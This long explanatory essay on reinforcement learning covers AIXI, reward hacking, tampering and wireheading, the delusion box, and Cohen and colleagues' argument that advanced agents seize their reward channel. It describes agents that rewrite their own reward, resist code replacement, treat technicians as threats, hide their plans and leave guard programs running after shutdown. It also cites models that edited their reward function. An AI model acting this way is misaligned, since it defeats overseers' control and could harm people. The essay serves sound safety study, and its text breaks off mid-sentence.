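# AIXI and learned policies as models of AI systems trained by reward

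## What it means to say that an AI maximizes reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine tries something without being shown the correct action and receives a number. The training procedure then adjusts the machine so that whatever came before the high numbers becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method to make programs play backgammon and robots sort waste, and companies now use it to turn language models into assistants and coding agents. People who describe it nearly always say that the machine "maximizes reward", but they can mean quite different things, and a dispute over how advanced AI systems will behave depends on which of them is true.

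A robot might tidy an office while a person follows it with a button, pressing it each time the robot drops a piece of trash in the bin. A press counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0. Such robots exist, though without the button. In Google's *Robotic deep RL at scale* (2023), robots roamed an office building looking for waste stations and moved misplaced cans and paper cups into the right bins.

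The *agent* is the part that learns and decides. The *environment* is everything the agent deals with, including the floor, the trash, the bin, the person, and even the robot's own motors, since the agent can only send them commands and see what happens. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *reward* is the number the agent gets back.

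In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set these pieces in a loop. At step *t* the agent receives a description of the situation, *S*ₜ, and picks an action, *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward, *R*ₜ₊₁, and a new situation, *S*ₜ₊₁. The quantity to make large is the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards up to the final step *T*:

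*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *R*ₜ₊₂ + … + *R*_T

The sum matters because the best action may bring no immediate reward. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that gets a reward of 1 for each can and -3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, searching may bring in a can right away and still be a worse choice than going home to recharge.

Sutton and Barto count as environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and they always place the computation of reward there because it defines the task. The button is therefore part of the environment. The path from the person's thumb to the stored number is called the *reward channel*. Placing it in the environment causes no trouble on paper, but nothing in the mathematics keeps a physical robot away from it, and a robot with an arm could reach the button or its wire.

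During training, rewards change the policy's weights. In deployment the policy runs, there may be no one giving rewards, and in the simplest case nothing the robot does changes its weights. In actual projects the two stages can overlap. Google's robots began with crude policies that rarely succeeded, practised in simulation, moved on to "robot classrooms" stocked with assorted objects and then, according to the trade-press account *We Can Sort Things Out*, went on learning while they did their rounds. The overlap matters for safety. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can interfere with its reward when it acts in the same environment that computes the reward, and a robot that learns on the job is the clearest case.

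### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the tidying robot maximizes reward may be stating a definition. Everitt and colleagues use the term "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), likewise, the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This usage rests on what Sutton called the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) of a single number received over time. Some doubt the hypothesis, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions examples of preference orderings that no reward depending only on the present situation and action can express. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns what a designer can write down as a reward and doesn't settle what a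 particular network will do after training on that reward.

The speaker may instead mean that training favours policies that score well. This is hard to deny. In the policy-gradient methods common today, each update shifts the weights so that actions followed by above-average reward become more likely, and after thousands of sessions the robot earns a lot of button presses. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because training finds a good policy among those it has tried, which may not be the best one possible. If the robot never touched the button during training, no update rewarded it for doing so.

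Networks with high scores can also have learned very different rules. Suppose the bin always stood by the window. A robot that had learned to carry trash to the window would have earned as many button presses as one that had learned to carry it to the bin, and the person with the button could not have known which rule the robot had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a real case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video-game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It also mentions a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

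The speaker may instead mean that the trained policy itself aims at reward. Testing that claim requires knowing what "aims at" means for a network. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its output), its reward signal or its overseers, and its beliefs about them guide its behavior. They note that a model can repeatedly get high reward without representing reward at all. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and say a model may show it on one kind of task but not another.

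This definition suggests an experiment with the robot. While trash still earns button presses, a robot with a trash habit and a reward-seeking robot behave alike. Suppose the robot understands speech, and someone tells it that from today the person will press the button for watering the plants instead. A reward-seeker will look for a watering can, while a robot with a trash habit will carry on with the trash.

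Confusion arises when people treat these three claims as interchangeable. Sutton and Barto write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", which can be read as any of the three. Conflating them is harmless for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, because AIXI is defined by a rule for picking the action with the highest expected future reward, and nothing else in the definition could favor a different action. The distinction matters for a neural network because its designers write the reward and the training procedure, but training produces the policy. The policy's high score describes its past performance, and showing what it is aiming at now takes a further argument.

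### What a language model knows before the first reward

The language models now at the centre of the dispute come to reinforcement learning by a different route from the robot's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into stages. In pretraining, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specialization in a particular task. Developers then refine it, partly by further training on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning. The reward can come from human judgment: people assess the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those assessments. In the terms of *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the language model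 is then the agent and the reward model is its environment. The reward can also come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose final training stage uses this second kind of reward. Its developers preferred it because every prompt they used had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the training signal.

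So reward is applied late in training and acts on behavior the model already has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning in Qwen models but failed in Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to earlier training, which had given Qwen, but not Llama, some tendency to correct itself that reward could strengthen.

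Pretraining also gives a language model information about reward, since text from across the internet includes introductions to reinforcement learning, descriptions of how companies grade their models, and a good deal of advice on getting code past a test suite. A robot that starts from clumsy movements has no concept of its reward button, so early training cannot reinforce any thought about it. But a language model can in principle reason about its grader from the start of reward training, and if that reasoning helps it score well, the update will strengthen the reasoning along with the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

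### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

When a system scores well in a way nobody wanted, it matters how. Suppose the robot learns to tip over the bin when the person is out of the room and then collect the same trash again. The person comes back, sees trash going into the bin, and presses the reward button. The scoring worked as built, but the office is no cleaner. This is called *reward hacking*. Sutton and Barto warn of it when they advise designers to reward a chess program for winning and never for capturing pieces, since the program might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

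*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that computes or delivers the reward, such as the robot pressing the button itself. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the information on which the reward depends, as when a robot whose overseer watches by camera hangs a photograph of a spotless floor in front of the lens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, though nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in under 1% of trials, and after a curriculum that may not arise outside a laboratory.

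*Wireheading*, in the narrow sense, is the extreme case of tampering, in which the robot jams the button down permanently and its reward no longer depends on trash. The classic animal example, which Everitt and colleagues cite, is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. They pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Papers use these terms differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for any manipulation of the measurement and treats it as a kind of reward hacking, whereas Everitt and colleagues exclude the gaming of an intact reward function from "tampering". The distinction between gaming and tampering is useful because the remedies differ. Describing a tidy office more carefully may stop the robot from tipping over the bin, but it does nothing about a robot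 that is holding the reward button.

A robot that presses its own reward button may not be aiming at reward. It may have bumped the button by accident during training, received a reward of 1, and acquired a habit of pressing it, much as it acquired the habit of picking up cups. To tell whether the robot is acting from habit or aiming at reward, one has to find out what it does when pressing the button stops producing reward, or when it learns of another way to get reward.

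### Where the positions part

There are three competing views of systems trained by reward. The first is that such a system, once capable enough, will resemble AIXI and take control of its reward channel when it can. The second is that the system is a network with habits shaped by past rewards, and that it may not care about reward at all, even if it understands its reward channel well. The third, which grew out of the other two, is that training can itself teach a network to pursue its grader's approval, because working out what the grader checks earns reward on many tasks.

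One disagreement is about what happens inside the network when it acts. AIXI compares possible courses of action by the reward each would bring. A trained network might also compare courses of action, which is called run-time search, but it might rank them by something other than reward. Or it might act from habit, without comparing them at all. Another disagreement is about whether training leads a network to act on its knowledge of its grader or leaves that knowledge unused, like much else the network knows. A further question is whether a network that starts out as a bundle of habits becomes more like AIXI as it grows more capable.

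These differences are clearest when the person leaves the button on a desk and goes to lunch. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that AIXI would use its intelligence to get hold of such a button, and that a system of this kind might behave perfectly in training while planning to take control after deployment. A robot that had learned only habits for dealing with trash would walk past the desk. It is harder to say what a robot trained into seeking approval would do, because that depends on what it takes the grader to be and why it wants the approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. They think that a reward-seeker might, in the limit, try to seize the reward process. A model that sought approval only to protect another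 objective would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect what it cares about.

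## AIXI and the delusion box

Anyone can check Demski and Garrabrant's claim that AIXI would go after the button, because AIXI is a formula, with no weights to inspect or training history to reconstruct. Hutter developed it in a series of papers and a 2005 book, and in a later retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he describes it as a mathematical model of a "super intelligent agent". AIXI builds on decision theory, which already settles what an agent should do when it knows the probability of each outcome, as Hutter (2007) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI extends that answer to an agent that starts without those probabilities.

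### How AIXI picks an action

At each step AIXI takes an action, *a*, and receives a percept, *o*. The percept contains a reward *r* between 0 and 1, along with everything else the agent senses. The history, *h*, is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The tidying robot's history would be a long list of motor commands, camera images and button presses.

AIXI doesn't know what produces its percepts, so it considers every computer program that could. Each program, *q*, takes actions as input and outputs percepts. One might simulate the office in detail, and another might print junk. AIXI discards a program as soon as it gets a percept wrong. The remaining programs form the set *Q*ₕ, which contains every program that outputs exactly the percepts in *h* when given the actions in *h*.

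Many programs survive at any time, and they disagree about what comes next, so AIXI weights them. A program that is |*q*| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|*q*|), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. The weights can't add up to more than 1 because, as *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* explains, no valid program is the opening stretch of a longer valid one. (Length depends on the programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how badly that choice can turn out.) The total weight of the survivors is

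ξ(*h*) = Σ 2^(−|*q*|), summed over all programs *q* in *Q*ₕ

AIXI predicts percepts using a distribution called ξ, the Greek letter "xi", which supplies the second half of its name. The probability of percept *o* after action *a*, ξ(*o* | *ha*), is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next output is *o*.

The remaining step is the choice of action. With AIXI's own prior and reward filled in, the rule in Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, has three lines:

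next action = the *a* with the highest *v*ₜ(*ha*)

*v*ₜ(*ha*) = Σₒ ξ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*ₜ(*hao*)

*v*ₜ(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *r* + maxₐ *v*ₜ(*ha*)

*v* stands for value and *t* for the present step. *ha* is the history *h* followed by action *a*, and *hao* also includes the percept *o* that comes next. The first line picks the most valuable action. The second defines an action's value as an average over the percepts that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The third defines the value of a history as the reward *r* that has just arrived plus the value of the best next action, which depends in turn on the percepts after it, and so on into the future.

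The horizon function *w* ends this. The length of the history in steps is |*h*|, and *w*(*t*, *k*) is 1 for any step *k* up to *m* steps ahead of the present and 0 after that. AIXI therefore adds up the rewards within a window of fixed length, which moves forward one step at a time.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs have survived. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the person presses the button when the robot bins a can. In the second, which is 11 bits long, the person presses it when the robot bins a paper cup. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The robot can bin one item per step and looks two steps ahead. If it starts with a can, there is a 2/3 chance that it gets a reward of 1, learns that cans are rewarded, and gets another 1 with a second can. There is a 1/3 chance that it gets nothing, learns that cups are rewarded, and gets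 1 on the second step. The expected total is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. Starting with a cup gives 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3, so AIXI picks up a can.

No computer can run this procedure over all programs. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in thinking about the limits of agents people could build.

AIXI uses reward very differently from a policy-gradient update, because it has no habits for reward to strengthen. It uses the rewards it has received as evidence, as when a reward of 0 eliminates the can program, and then adds up the rewards that the surviving programs predict. So AIXI can choose an action it has never taken if those programs predict that it will lead to reward.

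Once the button is back in the office, a program that simulates the office closely enough will include the button, the wire and the robot's arm, and will predict what happens to the reward when the arm presses the button. AIXI compares pressing the button with its other possible actions. The formula has no term for trash or for the person's wishes, and it adds up every *r* regardless of its cause. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* concludes that AIXI would hack its input channel if it had the chance.

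But AIXI may be unsure whether pressing the button would bring it reward. If it has never pressed the button, the hypotheses "reward follows trash in the bin" and "reward follows the button" have predicted the same percepts so far. Trying the button also takes time away from putting trash in the bin, so the attempt is worth making only if AIXI is sure enough that it would work.

### A box between the world and the senses

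Ring and Orseau answer this with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces percepts in the ordinary way, and the box, which applies a function, *d*, to each percept before the agent receives it. The agent writes this function. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every percept through unchanged.

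For the robot, the delusion box could be a chip that sits on the cable from the reward button and that the robot can reprogram at any time. The box stands for any similar shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. For agents that have a reward signal, Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the 1954 experiment in which rats stimulated their own brains.

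Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to there being a box, and let *r* now be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Here value means average reward per step, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent can set its reward to 1 and keep it there. If it doesn't exist, the attempt earns 0 at worst. So

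value of using the box > *P* × 1

Suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent earns *r*. If it doesn't, the agent earns 1 at best. So

value of not using it < *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1 = 1 − *P*(1 − *r*)

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower limit on the first value is above the upper limit on the second, which happens when *P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). Moving the terms in *P* to the left gives *P*(2 − *r*) > 1, or

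*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

A robot that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from tidying will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists, since 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. If it expects 0.9 per step, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%. A robot that does well by tidying has more to lose by looking for a box that doesn't exist, so it needs better evidence.

These percentages are upper limits. The derivation assumes the worst outcome for trying the box in a world without one and the best outcome for not trying it, so Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. If a robot that tried the box in a world without one still earned the same reward as if it hadn't tried, any probability above zero would be enough as long as *r* was below 1. The exact threshold therefore matters less than whether *P* can rise at all.

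Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can discover the delusion box. Their agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but a footnote supposes that it has already explored and that *P* is as high as the argument needs. For AIXI this is a substantial assumption. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides 2016), a master's thesis on software versions of AIXI, cites a proof by Orseau that AIXI doesn't explore enough to guarantee optimal behavior, even in the long run. In one of its simulations, the agent began with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps and sat in a corner the whole time, so it wouldn't have discovered a box on the next square.

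Other assumptions remove obstacles to using the box. The agent programs it and acts in the inner environment at the same moment, so using it takes no time. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nobody there can notice the new chip and remove it. And at this stage of the argument, nothing can harm the agent. A real robot that fiddled with its receiver might run down its battery or attract attention, and either risk would count against the attempt. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The threshold is one of the firmer results, since it follows from the set-up by algebra.

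The idea behind the delusion box predates it. According to a wiki page on the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were using the channel to teach it. The page cites a message to the SL4 mailing list, apparently from January 2005. In this version, the problem is with reward as a method of teaching, because users can steer AIXI only as long as it can't control the reward channel itself.

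### The box in a browser

Aslanides wrote approximations of AIXI that run on a web page. They consider a limited set of possible environments, rather than every program as AIXI does, and they sample possible futures rather than working through them all. In the ordinary version of the task, an agent explores a small maze of square tiles, looking for the one tile that dispenses reward.

To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent has visited the tile, every percept carries the largest reward that the software can safely represent, about 10^16. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser as usual until the new tile was within six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, it received the same reward for every action and did nothing useful.

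The thesis presents this demonstration as an illustration and gives no statistics for it. It confirms what the formula already implied, that a planner built on AIXI's rule takes the shortcut when it can predict the result. The agent turned towards the tile before ever standing on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect, much as Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the box. The demonstration also doesn't test their threshold, which depends on rewards between 0 and 1, because the tile's reward is so large. With a reward of 10^16, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the tile works gives an expected reward of ten million.

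This behavior follows from the agent's definition and is not a malfunction. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes reward hijacking as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Giving the agent something other than reward to maximize might avoid the problem.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau tried that with three more agents. All three predict and plan as AIXI does, but differ in the quantity they sum and the horizon over which they sum it.

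The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it achieves a fixed goal and 0 at all other times. Its horizon function halves the score for each step of delay, so it tries to finish quickly. It judges from its percepts alone whether it has reached the goal. Suppose the goal is to see a clean floor. Cleaning takes *l* steps, while the box can produce the right images in *n* steps. Using the box is then worth more than *P* × 2^(−*n*), and cleaning is worth at most 2^(−*l*), so the agent uses the box by the time *P* exceeds 2^(*n* − *l*). If cleaning takes ten steps and the box needs one, this threshold is 1/512, or about 0.2%. This agent needs far less evidence than the reward-seeking agent did, partly because its horizon function discounts delayed scores so heavily. Removing the reward signal doesn't stop the agent from using the box, because its goal still concerns what it sees.

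The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. The real office is complicated, so the agent would make many errors before learning exactly which program describes it, but fewer before learning that the office has some kind of box. Once more than half of the surviving weight belongs to programs with a box, the agent sets the box to output something regular, such as an endless blank image, and predicts that output.

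The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many programs as it can, and it scores higher the less weight the remaining programs have. Only the weight left *m* steps from now counts, so the agent can accept an uninformative stretch on the way. The delusion box is of little use to it, because the agent wrote the box's program and already knows what the box will output. Every program that contains a box predicts that output equally well, so seeing it eliminates none of them. To find out which of these programs is true, the agent needs percepts from the inner environment, and it loses them if the box replaces them.

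So only the knowledge-seeking agent abstains from using the box, and even that result has limits. Ring and Orseau formally state only that a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment will not use the box "consistently". They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their environments are also deterministic programs, in which a surprising percept always carries information. In a world with real randomness, an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck on noise. Aslanides tested two closely related agents in a maze with a dispenser that gave a reward at random, three times in four. Both agents stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because it was the only thing left that they couldn't predict. On average they explored about two-thirds of the maze in 200 steps. A third agent, which measured how much each percept changed its beliefs, didn't get stuck on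 the noise.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. But its designers intended it to investigate everything. Someone who wanted a tidy office would have a robot whose goal is not to tidy it, and nothing in the argument limits which things the robot might take apart to learn how they work.

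### When something can rewrite the agent

AIXI is defined as an agent outside the world it acts on, where nothing can damage it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop this assumption. They store the agent's code inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can read and change it, and an infinitely fast outside machine runs the code stored there. At each step the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a new version of its own code. It then receives a percept and the code that will run next, which may differ from the version it sent.

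They then define a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It explores when that helps it avoid danger, but it may stop exploring too soon. For example, suppose one of two actions deletes the agent for a single step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

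The reward-seeking agent's formula has no term for survival, but in a simple case the agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau allow only one alternative to the agent's original code, a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. They also suppose that the box can alter the reward while passing everything else through, so the agent still observes its real environment. The agent can set its reward to 1 at every step until the simpleton replaces it, after which the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's score, which is 1 while the original code survives and 0 otherwise. Because the two agents have the same horizon and add up the same numbers, they make the same choices.

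The result covers agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the limit. They infer from the special case that real reward-seeking agents with access to a box could, "under reasonable circumstances", act just like survival agents. This inference is looser than the argument before it, because much depends on what the replacement code would do. The agent protects its code only because the code keeps the box set to 1, so it would have no reason to resist new code that also held the reward at 1.

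This is still more worrying than the browser maze, where the agent wandered aimlessly once it had altered its sensors. Nothing in that maze could reset them. In an office, a technician could unplug the chip or install new software, and a robot that plans like AIXI would treat the technician as a threat to its future reward. On this account, wireheading doesn't make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau compare it with human drug use, but note that the reward-seeking agent keeps its ability to reason and continues to receive information about the world.

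A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent has to replace its percepts wholesale to get its score from the box, and then it can't detect danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might instead pursue its goal in the real environment if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", since learning about dangers means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, but it still has to learn to earn a score, so it doesn't reduce to a survival agent.

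Hutter took a milder view in his 2005 book. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that if there were nobody to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its feedback, because doing so was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. This argument has some merit if hacking the reward leaves the agent blind or distracted, as it does the prediction-seeking agent. But it fails in the case Ring and Orseau describe, where the agent can fix its reward at 1 and still observe its surroundings. The argument also depends on the agent's horizon, because AIXI counts only the rewards within it. A robot that looks an hour ahead has no reason today to prepare for a technician who is coming tomorrow.

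## The argument that any advanced agent will take over its reward

Ring and Orseau's result covers an agent that already suspects it has a delusion box and whose formula adds up reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, try to drop both conditions. Their agent must learn its goal from what it observes and plan in an environment it doesn't fully know. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will come to suspect that it could control its reward, and that this suspicion will lead it to intervene. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already written that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward.

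### Two explanations of every button press

The tidying robot gets a 1 whenever the person presses the button, and it has to work out why. The reward could track a state of the world, so that a 1 means there is trash in the bin, or it could track the signal, so that a 1 means a pulse has reached the robot's receiver, whatever sent it. The person means the reward to be about the trash and uses the button only to tell the robot about it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the difficulty of distinguishing "the message from the referent".

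As with AIXI, the robot's records can't show which hypothesis is right, because both have predicted every reward so far. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, so ten thousand more days of similar records would not change the odds.

However, the trash hypothesis is easier to refute than the signal hypothesis. Every reward the robot receives will arrive as a signal, so no reward can count against the signal hypothesis. But if the person leans on the button by accident while the floor is covered in cups, the simple version of the trash hypothesis is false. A version that allows for accidents would survive, but it takes longer to describe. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen makes a similar point about a machine that learns from statements people have labelled as true. One wrong label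 rules out the hypothesis that the labels track the truth, but not the hypothesis that they track what people type.

Replacing the button with some other source of information doesn't help much. Cohen and his co-authors also consider an agent that learns what people want by watching what they do, and find that it fails in a similar way. Cohen traces the problem to the agent's ignorance of how its environment works. Because of that ignorance, the agent has to consider many hypotheses about its goal, including some in which the goal is to control the physical equipment that delivers the information.

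### When a test is worth the time

The robot could separate the hypotheses by pressing the button itself. Suppose it plans 1,000 steps ahead and expects an average reward of 0.5 per step from tidying. If the signal hypothesis is true, the test press brings 1, and so does every press after it, for a total of 1,000. If the trash hypothesis is true, the press brings nothing and the robot goes back to tidying, for a total of 999 × 0.5 = 499.5. If it never tries, it gets 500 either way. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the signal hypothesis. The test is worth making when

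*p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 499.5 > 500

which is true for any *p* above about 0.1%.

Ring and Orseau's figure of 67%, for a robot that expected 0.5 per step, was an upper limit. They allowed for a worst case in which a failed attempt earns nothing, while a robot that never tries earns the full 1 per step if there is no box. Here the robot expects 0.5 per step from tidying under either hypothesis, and a failed test loses it only one step's reward. The threshold also depends on the horizon. A robot that looks only two steps ahead would use one of them for a test only if it gave the signal hypothesis a probability above 1/3.

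After a successful test, the robot can have a reward of 1 at every step, and the main thing that can lower its total is somebody taking the button away. Cohen expects a very capable agent to conceal its plan until people are powerless to stop it. It might, for example, start a second program that keeps guarding the reward channel after someone switches the first agent off. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news page on the paper, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

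### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay restates the assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will "do at least human-level hypothesis generation" about how its unknown environment works.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it is "likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning" and to "act rationally according to that understanding".
3. It is "not likely to have a large inductive bias against" the signal hypothesis in favor of the goal "we want the agent to learn".
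4. "The cost of experimenting to disentangle" the two hypotheses "is small according to both", and such experiments are possible.
5. Unless people could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something can't be done, it is "probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space".
6. When a game can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably manage to "beat a suboptimal agent" at it.

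The first three assumptions are about how the agent learns and plans. The fourth depends partly on the agent, whose horizon determines how much a lost step matters, and partly on whether its surroundings let it experiment without losing much reward. The last two are about what an agent can achieve in the world and whether it would win if people tried to stop it. An agent could therefore satisfy the first four and press its own reward button, but still be stopped by a technician who comes to fix it.

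The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. An inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses that an agent has before seeing any evidence, such as AIXI's preference for short programs. Cohen grants that the assumption probably fails for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a short description, while the rival description has to include the earth, a computer on it that simulates the games, and the memory cell that records who won.

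In AIXI, if the signal hypothesis takes ten more bits to state than its rival, it gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight, which is close to the 0.1% at which the 1,000-step robot's test becomes worthwhile. If it takes a hundred more bits, no realistic horizon would justify the test. Cohen answers that an agent doing useful work in the economy has to model the real world anyway, and may well start from a ready-made model of it. The office robot's model already contains the button and the wire, so the signal hypothesis needs few extra bits. That is plausible for a robot, but the argument doesn't establish how many extra bits a given learning system would need.

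Cohen is least sure of the second, third and fourth assumptions. Using estimates he calls deliberately optimistic, he gives a 40% chance that the second fails for at least 40% of extremely advanced agents, a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%. But he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerous agent breaks at least one assumption without its developers trying to make it do so. He adds up the probabilities he gives to the routes to survival, most of which involve people preventing such agents from running, and gets 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are his own judgments, and he wrote the essay for a prize competition that asked for such probabilities.

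Critics of the first assumption doubt that a trained network is trying to get reward. Cohen replies that a system can't score very well on unfamiliar tasks without trying to. Another objection is that good planning doesn't lead to tampering, even in an agent that plans as well as AIXI does.

### Taking the goal out of the percept

AIXI tampers with its reward because its formula adds up *r*, and *r* is part of the percept. Its unlimited computing power makes it good at getting control of *r* but isn't the reason it does so. An equally powerful planner that added up something else might have no reason to control *r*.

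Hibbard proposed a planner that builds a model of the environment from its history. Its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, takes the state of the world in that model as input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also used no reward signal, but its goal was to see a clean floor, so images of a clean floor satisfied that goal. With Hibbard's utility function, the goal would be a clean floor in the model. If a robot with this goal hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, its model then contains a photograph with a dirty floor behind it, so its score doesn't improve.

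Hibbard supports the idea by introspection. He writes that he doesn't become a meth addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his family, and he cares about them now. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) compare the two kinds of agent to people offered a place in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant delusions and cuts its occupant off from the real world. A reward maximizer would enter, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

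A related design uses a function that scores the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Dewey (2011), who called it observation-utility maximization. The history includes the robot hanging up the photograph, so the function can withhold credit for the spotless images that follow. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that policy. They add that this is of little practical use, because a designer who could write such a function could program the policy directly.

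Hibbard's 2012 paper gave examples of agents that don't delude themselves, though Everitt and colleagues note that it covered only specific cases. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but thinks an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters before it led to wireheading. For example, a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot themselves.

The harder problem is writing the utility function. A person can teach a robot to tidy by pressing a reward button, without being able to define trash. The designer of a utility agent has to define trash in advance, in terms of what the robot's model contains. Everitt and Hutter think this may be very hard when the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read.

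### Using reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter therefore tried to keep the reward button while removing the agent's incentive to press it. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent assumes there is a true utility function, doesn't know what it is, and treats reward as evidence about it.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, predicts what will happen: *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of then observing reward *r*. The second, *C*, is about what is good: *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function, and *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) is that probability after the agent has seen reward *r* in state *s*. The value of an action is

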